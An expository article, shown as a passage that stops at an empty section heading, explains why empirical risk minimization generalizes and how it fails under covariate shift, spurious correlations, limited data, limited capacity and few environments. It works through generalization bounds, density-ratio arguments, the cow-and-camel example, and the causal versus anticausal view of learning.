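# Why empirical risk minimization works in standard supervised learning, and when it fails under distribution shift, limited data or limited capacity

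## What is empirical risk minimization, and what does it guarantee?

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model from examples. A programmer chooses a set of candidate models, and the training procedure searches for the one with the lowest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on the training examples. Most supervised learning, which trains models on inputs paired with correct answers, uses some form of ERM. Examples include fitting a straight line by least squares and training a neural network to classify photographs.

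Statistical learning theory, the theory behind ERM, began in Russia in the 1960s and became widely popular in the 1990s along with the support vector machine (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). It explains why a low average loss on training examples should carry over to new examples, provided they come from the same source. If they come from a different source, the model can fail badly. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The network classifies the pictures by landscape, so it misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a beach.

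### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

Write $X$ for an input, such as a photograph, and $Y$ for its label. A predictor $f$ turns the input into a predicted label $f(X)$, and a loss function $\ell(f(X),Y)$ puts a number on how wrong the prediction is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Squared loss, $(Y-f(X))^2$, suits numerical labels. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under the distribution $P$ that generates inputs and labels:

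$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

With zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate on new examples. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the programmer does have is $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, and from these comes the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

ERM selects a model $\hat f$ that minimizes $\hat R$ over a model class $\mathcal H$, the set of functions that the programmer allows. The class might contain all linear functions, or every function that a certain network can compute under some setting of its weights. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf et al., 2026) describes ERM in terms of distributions. The training set defines an empirical distribution with weight $1/n$ on each example, and ERM minimizes the risk under this distribution instead of $P$. The empirical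 distribution puts no weight on inputs outside the training set, which causes many of ERM's failures.

Suppose for a moment that $P$ were known. Under squared loss the best possible predictor would then be the conditional mean, $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average label among all cases with input $x$. To see why, fix an input $x$ and split the error in two:

$$Y-f(x)=\big(Y-m(x)\big)+\big(m(x)-f(x)\big).$$

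Now square both sides and average over the labels that occur at $x$. The cross term vanishes, because $Y-m(x)$ averages to zero by the definition of $m(x)$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f(x))^2\mid X=x\right]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x)+\big(m(x)-f(x)\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $f$, and the squared term is zero exactly when $f(x)=m(x)$. This holds at every input $x$, regardless of how often $x$ occurs, so $m$ is the best predictor overall.

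When the labels are 0 and 1, the conditional mean is the probability $P(Y=1\mid X=x)$. MIT's lecture notes *Classification Fundamentals* prove that no classifier has a lower expected zero-one loss than the Bayes classifier, which predicts 1 whenever this probability exceeds one half. Classification networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the optimal predictor under cross-entropy is also a conditional expectation.

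### Where the error comes from

Even the best predictor makes mistakes when the input does not fully determine the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of the people who are 1.70 meters tall are male, then any guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time. Under squared loss, with male coded as 1 and female as 0, the best prediction at that height is 0.6, and the unavoidable loss is the variance, $0.6\times0.4=0.24$.

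Let $R^*$ be the risk of the best possible predictor, and $f_{\mathcal H}$ the model with the lowest risk in the class. The risk of the ERM solution then splits into three parts:

$$R(\hat f)=\underbrace{R^*}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal H})-R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Approximation error arises when the model class does not contain the best predictor. A straight line cannot match a curved relation, however many points it is fitted to. A model class that contains the true relation between input and label is well-specified and has no approximation error; any other class is misspecified. Estimation error arises because the sample is finite, so a mediocre model may happen to look better on it than the best one. More data reduces estimation error but not approximation error or irreducible error. Irreducible error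 can be reduced only by changing the inputs, for instance by measuring weight as well as height.

The two reducible terms both depend on the capacity of the class, which is the range of functions it can represent after any limits that regularization sets. (Regularization is anything that keeps a model from extreme solutions, such as a penalty on large weights.) More capacity lowers the approximation error and, in the classical picture, raises the estimation error. These terms are closely related to "bias" and "variance", and many authors use those names for them, but the two pairs are not identical. As *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out, approximation error concerns the best model in the class, whereas bias concerns the average prediction of the models that training produces on different samples. In practice, training a large model rarely reaches the exact minimum of the empirical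 risk, and *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) counts the resulting shortfall as a further term, the optimization error.

### A guarantee for a finite class

How large can the estimation error get? For a class with finitely many models and losses between 0 and 1, a short derivation gives the answer. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expectation. For a single model that somebody picked before looking at the data,

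$$P\left(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the empirical risk of such a model lies within 0.014 of its true risk with 95% confidence.

ERM, however, picks its model after looking at the data, so the inequality does not apply to $\hat f$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. Similarly, if a million models label 20 test examples by coin flip, about one of them on average will get all 20 right, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. Its true error rate is still one half.

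The remedy is to demand that the empirical risk be accurate for every model in the class at once. The chance that at least one model has a misleading empirical risk is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, which is $2|\mathcal H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. The result, in the two-sided form given by Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

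$$|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\le\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

One more step, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf spell out, turns this into a statement about ERM:

$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+\varepsilon\le\hat R(f_{\mathcal H})+\varepsilon\le R(f_{\mathcal H})+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat f$ minimizes the empirical risk, so no other model can have a lower one. The outer two use the accuracy of the empirical risk, once for $\hat f$ and once for $f_{\mathcal H}$. The estimation error, also known as the excess risk relative to the class, therefore obeys

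$$R(\hat f)-R(f_{\mathcal H})\le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln(40{,}000{,}000)\approx17.5$, so $\varepsilon\approx0.030$ and the bound is about 0.06. This means that, with 95% confidence, ERM picks a model whose error rate is within 6 percentage points of the best in the million. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, rising only to about 0.08 for a trillion. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

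In the easiest case, the labels contain no noise and some model in the class gets every one of them right. Zhao proves that any model without training errors then has a risk of at most $(\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is 0.0017 for the same numbers. This bound is tighter because the proof only has to show that a bad model is unlikely to label all $n$ training examples correctly, rather than that every model's risk is estimated accurately. A model with error rate $\varepsilon$ labels them all correctly with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

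The guarantee holds whatever the shape of $P$, but it is only relative to the best model in the class. If all million models are bad, ERM returns a bad model, and the bound still holds.

### Memorization, and networks that fit everything

Allowing every possible function removes the approximation error, but ERM can then return a classifier that predicts poorly on new inputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with label $-1$ below 0.5 and $+1$ from 0.5 upward. A classifier stores the training examples, returns the stored label when an input matches one of them, and predicts $+1$ for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero, so it is an ERM solution over the class of all functions. Its true risk is one half, the same as guessing. More data does not help, since a new input almost never matches a stored one.

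Seldin gives a finite version. Suppose a school has $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class contains all $2^{2n}$ assignments of "even" and "odd" to IDs, and the training set covers at most half of the students. ERM can match every observed birthday, but the training data give no information about the remaining students, so its expected error is at least one quarter. The finite-class bound gives no useful guarantee here, because with $2^{2n}$ models it is above 1.6 for any $n$, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

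Most model classes used in practice are infinite because their weights are real numbers. The standard extension replaces the number of models with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of parameters is generally a poor substitute for the VC dimension. Zhao gives the example of $\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$, a family with a single parameter $a$ and infinite VC dimension. For networks of simple threshold units, the VC dimension grows at most slightly faster than the number of weights, so the bound becomes useful only once there are at least about as many examples as weights. Similarly, a network with $p$ weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32p}$ settings, so the finite-class bound drops below 1 only with more than about 44 examples per weight.

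Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit the training data exactly in many different ways, and the bounds then guarantee nothing useful. In an experiment that Zhao recounts, Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to real images. Deep networks trained in the ordinary way still fitted those labels almost perfectly, though their test accuracy was at chance. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that ordinary training on natural images keeps such networks within a much smaller class. The same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are genuine, so any bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover both cases and cannot be small.

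A rule that fits the training data exactly can still predict well on new inputs. In the earlier task with the threshold at 0.5, a nearest-neighbor rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Like the memorizing classifier, it has zero empirical risk, but it errs only on inputs between 0.5 and the midpoint of the two training inputs on either side of 0.5. That interval shrinks as data accumulates. The rule does less well when labels are noisy. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work out a case in which 10% of labels are wrong at random. The best possible error rate is then 10%, and the nearest-neighbor rule ends up near 18% however large the sample, which is still much better than guessing.

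Both rules minimize the empirical risk over the class of all functions, but one of them is useless. The definition of ERM doesn't specify which to choose. For an overparameterized network, the training algorithm determines which solution is found, for example by favoring solutions with small weights (minimum-norm solutions). The MIT notes report that test performance often keeps improving as a model grows past the point where it can fit its training data exactly. The number of models in the class isn't enough to explain this, because the explanation also depends on the data and the training algorithm.

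### One distribution, or several

Seldin states the two assumptions behind the guarantee: the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and new examples come from that same distribution. The independence assumption lets us apply Hoeffding's inequality. It fails in drug discovery, for example, where chemists choose which compounds to test in the laboratory, so the labeled compounds are not a random sample of any population.

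The bound applies to test data only if they come from the same distribution as the training data, because $R$ is the risk under that distribution. In Seldin's example, the bound for a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* still holds for newspaper prose but doesn't apply to tweets. Researchers often arrange for the assumption of a common distribution to hold. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues object that data are not shuffled in nature, and that shuffling destroys information about how the data vary between sources. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, adds that ERM was "never meant to be a method for out of distribution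 generalization", that is, for test data from a different distribution.

To describe what can change, factor the joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X).$$

$P(X)$ is the distribution of inputs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the distribution of labels for a given input. An environment is one of several related distributions of inputs and labels, such as the distribution for one hospital or one country. If $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every environment, the problem has a stable conditional. A covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.

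The cows and camels example shows how these terms fit together. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training environments, with photographs from different countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other, 90% do. To get definite numbers, we also assume that half of all pictures show cows, every camel stands on sand, and the animal's shape always identifies it. We then add a third environment, a beach region where only 10% of the cows stand on grass.

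| Environment | Cows on grass | Share of sandy pictures that show a cow | Error of the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" | Error of a rule based on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training country | 80% | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| Second training country | 90% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Beach region | 10% | 47% | 45% | 0% |

Going from one row to another is a covariate shift. The mix of pictures changes, but a given picture has the same label wherever it was taken. The relation between the background alone and the label, however, varies from row to row. Background is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Shape is a core feature, whose relation to the label holds in every environment.

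Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, the examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Cows on sand are a minority group. A model can have a low average error and still fail on a minority group. If the two training countries contribute equally many pictures, the background rule has an error rate of 7.5% on the combined data, but it misclassifies every cow on sand. Its worst-group error, the error rate on the group where a model does worst, is therefore 100%.

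Shifts also differ in how far they take the test data from the training data. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Cows on sand are within the training support here, since they make up 7.5% of the training pictures, compared with 45% in the beach region. If the pictures in this group are otherwise alike in training and testing, each is six times as likely at test time as in training, a factor called its density ratio. If every training cow had stood on grass, cows on sand would be outside the training support and would have no finite density ratio. Two supports are disjoint if they share no inputs, as when a model is trained on photographs and tested on pencil drawings.

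The shape rule has the lower risk on the combined training pictures, 0% against 7.5%. With unlimited pictures and a model class that contains the shape rule, ERM would select it, as Arjovsky notes about this example. The spurious correlation therefore cannot by itself explain a failure on beach pictures. Something else must also be inadequate, such as the training data's coverage of the test inputs, the number of examples or the model's capacity.

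## Why does a stable labeling rule let ERM survive a change in the inputs?

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky and colleagues, ends with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric asks why models trained with ERM sometimes absorb spurious correlations, since ERM is supposed to be an optimal way to learn from data. Irma replies that it is optimal only under certain assumptions. Training and test examples must come from the same distribution, and the capacity of the model class must become small relative to the number of examples. Even then, ERM can reach zero test error only if some function in the class makes no errors.

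Eric and Irma begin with the assumption of a common distribution. When data come from several environments, either $P(X)$ or $P(Y\mid X)$ can change. Eric thinks $P(Y\mid X)$ rarely changes in ordinary supervised learning, because people produce the labels by looking at the input, as when an annotator sees a photograph and writes "cow". If annotators everywhere work in the same way, a new collection of photographs changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$. Irma concludes that ERM then has a great chance of succeeding, and that this "explains why ERM is so good at supervised learning". Eric adds that ERM could still fail if the environments have disjoint inputs, or if there is too little data or capacity.

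Arjovsky's thesis states the conversation's argument in a form closer to a theorem. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ is the same in every environment. If the environments also share their supports, and the number of examples and the capacity of the model both tend to infinity, then ERM recovers the conditional expectation and generalizes to all the environments. Arjovsky concludes that if a model trained on such a problem relies on the background of the picture, then "one of these three things has to be false".

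The memorizing classifier described earlier came from the class of all functions, so it had unlimited capacity, and more data did not help it. The wording in the dialogue is safer because it requires the ratio of capacity to examples to go to zero, which means capacity may grow as long as the data grow faster.

Irma's explanation is also narrower than it seems. A stable labeling rule explains why a model can keep working when people use it on a different mix of inputs. On an ordinary benchmark, the training and test examples come from one shuffled pool, so the standard guarantee already applies, whether or not the labels would stay stable elsewhere. Irma assumes that real labels are stable enough for the explanation to hold, but that is an empirical question.

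The two texts use "realizable" in different senses, which can make them look contradictory. In the dialogue, a problem is realizable if some function in the model class has zero error. In the thesis, it is realizable if $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ is the same in all environments, whatever the model class. Guessing sex from height meets the thesis's definition if the relation between height and sex is the same everywhere, but it fails the dialogue's because no function of height gets everybody right. If one function does have zero error in every environment, the label equals that function of the input in all of them, so the conditional expectation is stable too. The terms "stable conditional" and "well-specified" distinguish the two ideas.

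### Why the mix of inputs cancels out

The proof is short for squared loss. It starts from the split of the error at a single input into a variance and a squared distance. Averaging that split over the inputs of an environment $e$ gives

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}^e\left[\mathrm{Var}^e(Y\mid X)\right]+\mathbb{E}^e\left[(f(X)-m_e(X))^2\right],$$

where $m_e(x)$ is the average label at input $x$ in that environment. No model can reduce the first term. The second is the excess risk over the best possible predictor, and it equals the mean squared distance between $f$ and $m_e$.

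Now pool the training data. Let $\pi_e$ be the share of examples that come from environment $e$, and $p_e(x)$ the density of input $x$ there. The average label at $x$ in the pooled data is

$$m_{\text{pool}}(x)=\frac{\sum_e \pi_e\,p_e(x)\,m_e(x)}{\sum_e \pi_e\,p_e(x)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the environments' values at $x$, with more weight on environments where $x$ is more common. If those values differ, the pooled value changes with the mix of data. If they all equal $m(x)$, the weights cancel and $m_{\text{pool}}(x)=m(x)$ for any mix.

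Suppose the model class contains $m$ and training finds the exact minimizer of the pooled risk. The minimizer then has zero excess risk. Since excess risk is the average squared distance from $m$, the minimizer must equal $m$ except perhaps on a set of inputs that has zero probability in training. It therefore also has zero excess risk under any test distribution that has the same $m$ and gives this set zero probability. Even if an adversary chose such a test distribution after seeing the trained model, no predictor would have lower risk than the one ERM found.

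With squared loss, the whole distribution of labels doesn't have to be stable. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the average label at each input is the same in training and testing. One laboratory may therefore measure the label less precisely than another, as long as neither measures too high or too low on average. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) also assumes less than full equality of the conditional distributions.

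The test error can still rise when the rule stays optimal, with zero excess risk, because the noise term in $R^e(f)$ depends on the environment. In the earlier example of guessing sex from height, the best possible rule is wrong 40% of the time in a population where everybody is 1.70 meters tall, no matter how well it did in the training population. A drop in test accuracy alone therefore does not show that ERM has learned a spurious correlation.

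The same proof works for cross-entropy and zero-one loss, because the best prediction at an input does not depend on how often that input occurs. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) analyzes likelihood-based training. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM), the alternative proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, both converge to $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ under covariate shift. IRM therefore has no advantage on these problems when data is unlimited.

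### What happens if the environments disagree

The proof depends heavily on the cancellation. For example, suppose that annotators in half of all environments label a certain sentence offensive 90% of the time, while annotators in the other half do so 10% of the time. In the pooled data the sentence is labeled offensive 50% of the time, so a classifier given only the sentence is wrong half the time. A classifier that was also given the annotator group would be wrong only 10% of the time.

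Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove a general version of this. Pooled ERM targets the best classifier for the average environment. If one classifier is the best in every environment, information about the environment cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. If the best classifier varies, ignoring that information raises the lowest achievable error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. Here $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the gap in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up once the environment information is known, and $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on how often the best classifiers disagree when two values of that information are drawn independently for the same input. For the offensive sentence, $\gamma=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, so the pooled classifier's error rate must be at least 20 percentage points higher, and the actual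 increase is 40.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a case in which they expected no disagreement, using the PACS dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, such as dogs and guitars. They trained linear classifiers on features from large pretrained image models, using three of the styles for training and the fourth for testing. One version of the classifier also received a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". With features from a small DINOv2 model, the description raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%. The gain was only 0.2 points with a large DINOv2 model, and both versions scored 98.6% with a large CLIP model. A large DINOv3 model still gained 0.8 points, half as much as the small DINOv3 model. These results fit their theory that a limited model class can benefit from such descriptions even if a single classifier is best everywhere,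 and that the benefit disappears as the class grows.

The PACS results are weaker evidence for the proof about ERM because no sketch is also a photograph. The supports are disjoint, so the high accuracy on the unseen style must come from the pretrained features. Zhu and colleagues give disjoint supports as an example of a case where one classifier is best in every environment. If no input occurs in two environments, an input's correct label cannot differ between them, so a single function can correctly label photographs in one part of the input space and sketches in another.

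When environments share no inputs, a stable conditional is easy to satisfy but useless, because it restricts the test labels only at inputs that also occur in training. The premise about labels therefore has to be combined with the condition on supports.

### How much a change in the inputs can cost

Real training never delivers the exact minimizer of the risk, so it matters how a small error in training translates into an error at test time. Write $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ for the two input densities and let $C$ be the largest density ratio,

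$$C=\sup_x \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Amortila and colleagues describe the following argument as classical. Write the excess test risk as an integral, then multiply and divide by the training density:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[(f-m)^2\right]&=\int (f(x)-m(x))^2\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dx\\
&\le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(f-m)^2\right].
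\end{aligned}$$

So the excess population risk on the test distribution is at most $C$ times the excess population risk on the training distribution. The first line relies on stability because it uses the same $m$ on both sides. If the labeling rule changed too, the distance to the old $m$ would be a poor guide to the test error.

$C$ is at least 1, because both densities integrate to 1 and the test density therefore cannot be smaller than the training density everywhere. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. The inequality becomes an equality when all the model's errors fall on inputs where the density ratio is at its maximum.

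Combining this with a finite-sample bound shows what the shift costs in data. For a finite, well-specified class with predictions and labels between $-1$ and 1, the proof by Amortila and colleagues gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[(\hat f-m)^2\right]\le C\cdot\frac{56\,\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{3n}.$$

For a million models, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.03 without a shift. With a shift of $C=9$, it rises to about 0.28, and bringing it back to 0.03 takes 90,000 examples. Amortila and colleagues describe this as the shift dividing the effective sample size by $C$, and add that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. The bound still goes to zero as $n$ grows, so in the well-specified case ERM still converges under a bounded shift, but more slowly.

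$C$ can be infinite even when the training and test inputs have the same support. Suppose both follow normal distributions with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in training and 2 at test time. Each distribution can produce any real number, so the supports are identical. But the density ratio is $\tfrac12 e^{3x^2/8}$, which is about 15 at $x=3$ and about 5,900 at $x=5$, and it grows without bound. The exact minimizer would still be optimal at test time, but this bound gives no guarantee for an approximate one, because a tiny training error far from the center can become a large test error. The thesis's condition on supports is enough for its claim about the limit, but finite data require a stronger condition.

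The bound also applies to each training environment. If $k$ environments contribute equally to the pool, the density of any one of them is at most $k$ times the pooled density. The excess risk of pooled ERM on any one training environment is therefore at most $k$ times its excess risk on the pool.

### Cows and camels in four cells

The cow and camel problem is a good test case if every combination of animal and background occurs in training. Suppose cows on grass and camels on sand each make up 45% of the training pictures, while cows on sand and camels on grass each make up 5%. The animal's shape always determines the label. At test time, the proportions are reversed, but what the pictures look like within each combination doesn't change.

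| Cell | Share in training | Share after the flip | Density ratio | Error of the background rule | Error of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 5% | 1/9 | 0% | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 5% | 1/9 | 0% | 0% |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 45% | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 45% | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| All pictures | 100% | 100% | at most 9 | 10% in training, 90% after the flip | 0% in both |

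The shape rule is right in every cell, so no reweighting of the cells can hurt it. The background rule goes from an error rate of 10% to 90%. That is exactly the ninefold increase the bound allows, because all its mistakes fall in the two cells where the density ratio is 9. (The bound for squared loss applies to error rates here, since both the labels and the predictions are 0 or 1, and a squared difference between them is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.)

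As before, only the relation between the background alone and the label changes: 90% of the pictures with grass show a cow in training, and 10% do after the flip. To see where the change comes from, write $B$ for the background and average over everything else in the picture:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid B=b]=\mathbb{E}\left[m(X)\mid B=b\right].$$

The function $m$ stays fixed, but the flip changes which pictures have background $b$, so the average of $m$ over those pictures changes too. A change in the inputs alone can therefore reverse the correlation between one feature and the label. The argument holds for a model that uses the full input correctly, but not for one that relies on the background instead.

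ERM's reason to prefer the shape rule comes entirely from the minority groups, because both rules get every majority picture right.

Models that only come close to the minimum training risk can perform very differently after the inputs change. Suppose two classifiers each have a 1% error rate on the training distribution. One misclassifies a tenth of the minority pictures and no others, so its error rate rises to 9% after the flip. The other misclassifies only majority pictures, so its error rate falls to about 0.1%. ERM ranks the two equally because their training risk is the same.

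*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) contains a synthetic version of the problem, also with four combinations of animal and background. The animal features alone determine the label, but they are a hundred times smaller in scale than the background features. A linear model that relies only on the animal therefore needs large weights to reach zero error. This solution is in the model class, but a training procedure that favors small weights is biased against it.

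Data and capacity are never infinite, so at least one of the thesis's conditions is false in any real failure. Concluding that some condition was false therefore does little to explain the failure. It is more useful to estimate how far each condition is from holding and how much of the error that gap accounts for. The conditions also leave out the training algorithm, which determines which model is selected when several fit the training data equally well.

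### When the environments themselves come from a random source

ERM has another claim to optimality, and it doesn't need stable labels. Suppose that nature picks each environment at random from some fixed source, and that training and test environments both come from this source. Arjovsky points out that ERM is then an optimal principle for minimizing the average risk over environments, provided nobody knows anything more about the source. The reason is that the average over environments of the risk is just the risk under the average distribution:

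$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[R^e(f)\right]=\mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P^e}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\bar P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right],\qquad \bar P=\mathbb{E}_e[P^e].$$

The problem is again ordinary supervised learning, except that each independent draw is a whole environment, such as a hospital, rather than a single example, such as a patient.

It follows that the number of environments matters more than the number of examples in each. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, derive a bound for $k$ environments with $m$ examples each. It allows both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ to vary. For typical model classes, the average risk of the ERM solution approaches the best in the class at a rate of

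$$O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mk}}\right)+O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

More examples per environment shrink the first term but not the second. At 95% confidence, for a loss between 0 and 1, one part of their bound is $2\sqrt{\ln(80)/(2k)}$, where $k$ is the number of environments. It is about 0.3 with 100 environments and about 0.9 with ten. With two it is 2.1, which is above the maximum loss, so the bound guarantees nothing no matter how many pictures each environment supplies. These are upper limits, and easy problems can need far fewer environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that a learner may need very few environments if they resemble each other, even when the model class is complex.

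An example from Arjovsky's thesis shows what can go wrong with two. A cause $X_1$ is random noise with variance 1. The label is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, and a third variable is an effect of the label, $X_2=\beta Y+\text{noise}$, where both noise terms also have variance 1. The number $\beta$ depends on the environment. It is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from both inputs is

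$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\frac{X_1+\beta X_2}{1+\beta^2},$$

which changes with $\beta$, so this problem has no stable conditional. Least squares on an equal mix of the two environments gives roughly $0.18X_1+0.05X_2$. The weight on $X_2$ looks small, but $X_2$ is itself ten or twenty times as large as $Y$. The mean squared error is 0.18 on the training mix, compared with 1 for the rule that predicts $X_1$. In a test environment with $\beta=-200$, the fitted model's error is about 277, and the rule that predicts $X_1$ still has an error of 1.

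Many random environments could have prevented this. If positive and negative values of $\beta$ of the same size were equally likely, the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$ would average out over many environments, and linear least squares would use only $X_1$. But two environments drawn this way have the same sign of $\beta$ half the time, and then $X_2$ looks reliable in the pooled data. Arjovsky argues that the usual tools of deep learning do not solve this problem, because the choice of architecture and optimizer restricts the predictor within one environment but does not specify how environments relate to one another. Two or three environments are too few to infer that relationship from the data.

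Even with an unlimited supply of environments, ERM guarantees only a low average error across them. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two candidate models. One has an error rate of 30% in every environment. The other has no errors in half of the environments and an error rate of 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average is 25%, although its worst case is much worse. Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy that uses the spread of the error across environments. If a model's error rate averages 5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, then at most one environment in ten can have an error rate above 14%, but the error in that tenth could be any amount higher.

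Random sampling of environments is also a strong assumption. Arjovsky considers it plausible for hospitals that collect their data independently, if the new hospital is chosen the same way as the old ones. It is less plausible for a search engine or a recommendation system, because data from past users change what the system shows, and this changes how future users behave.

Most of these difficulties disappear when the conditional is stable and the class is well specified. The same predictor is then best in every environment, so minimizing average excess risk doesn't conflict with minimizing the worst case. More environments help only by covering more inputs. Arjovsky remarks that, with infinite data, the cow and camel problem can be solved from any single environment whose support is large enough. In practice, though, covering enough inputs can still take a great many environments. Eric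 observes that zero training error makes sense if some model in the class can achieve zero error everywhere, but he limits the claim to the union of the training supports and adds that it would require data from lots of environments.

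## Is the relation between input and label really stable in practice?

The proof that ERM still works when the input distribution changes assumes that a given input has the same average label in every environment. Whether real data satisfy this assumption depends largely on where the labels come from, and researchers disagree even about simple cases such as handwritten digits.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

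*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) divides prediction problems by the direction of cause and effect. In causal learning, the input causes the label, as when predicting from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it. The splicing machinery is much the same across species, although the sequences differ. In anticausal learning, the label causes the input. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 leads to the hand movements that produce the image.

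Their main assumption is that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the distribution of causes changes, there is then no reason to expect the mechanism to change with it. In causal learning the mechanism is $P(Y\mid X)$, so a new mix of inputs should leave it alone. In anticausal learning the mechanism is $P(X\mid Y)$, and $P(Y\mid X)$ follows from Bayes' rule:

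$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}.$$

The right-hand side contains $P(Y)$. A change in how common the labels are can therefore change $P(Y\mid X)$ even if the mechanism stays fixed.

Suppose that 2% of handwritten sevens and 1% of handwritten ones look like the same scrawl, and that no other digit ever does. If ones and sevens are equally common, the scrawl is a seven with probability 2/3. If ones are ten times as common, the probability falls to 1/6, and the best guess changes from 7 to 1. But a clearly written 7 is still a 7 however rare sevens become, because nobody writing another digit produces that image. A change in $P(Y)$ therefore changes $P(Y \mid X)$ only for inputs that more than one label can produce. Digit recognition could be anticausal and still have a nearly stable $P(Y \mid X)$, as long as most digits are legible.

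Schölkopf and colleagues present their argument as a source of insight and prove no theorems. They also assume that no hidden variable influences both input and label. If the mechanism is independent of the causes, extra unlabeled inputs should not help in causal learning but may help in anticausal learning, where $P(X)$ carries information about $P(Y\mid X)$. They report that results from three earlier studies support this prediction. These results test the independence assumption but don't measure how much $P(Y\mid X)$ varies between environments.

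Independence means only that a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. The mechanism may still change for other reasons.

### What the annotator sees

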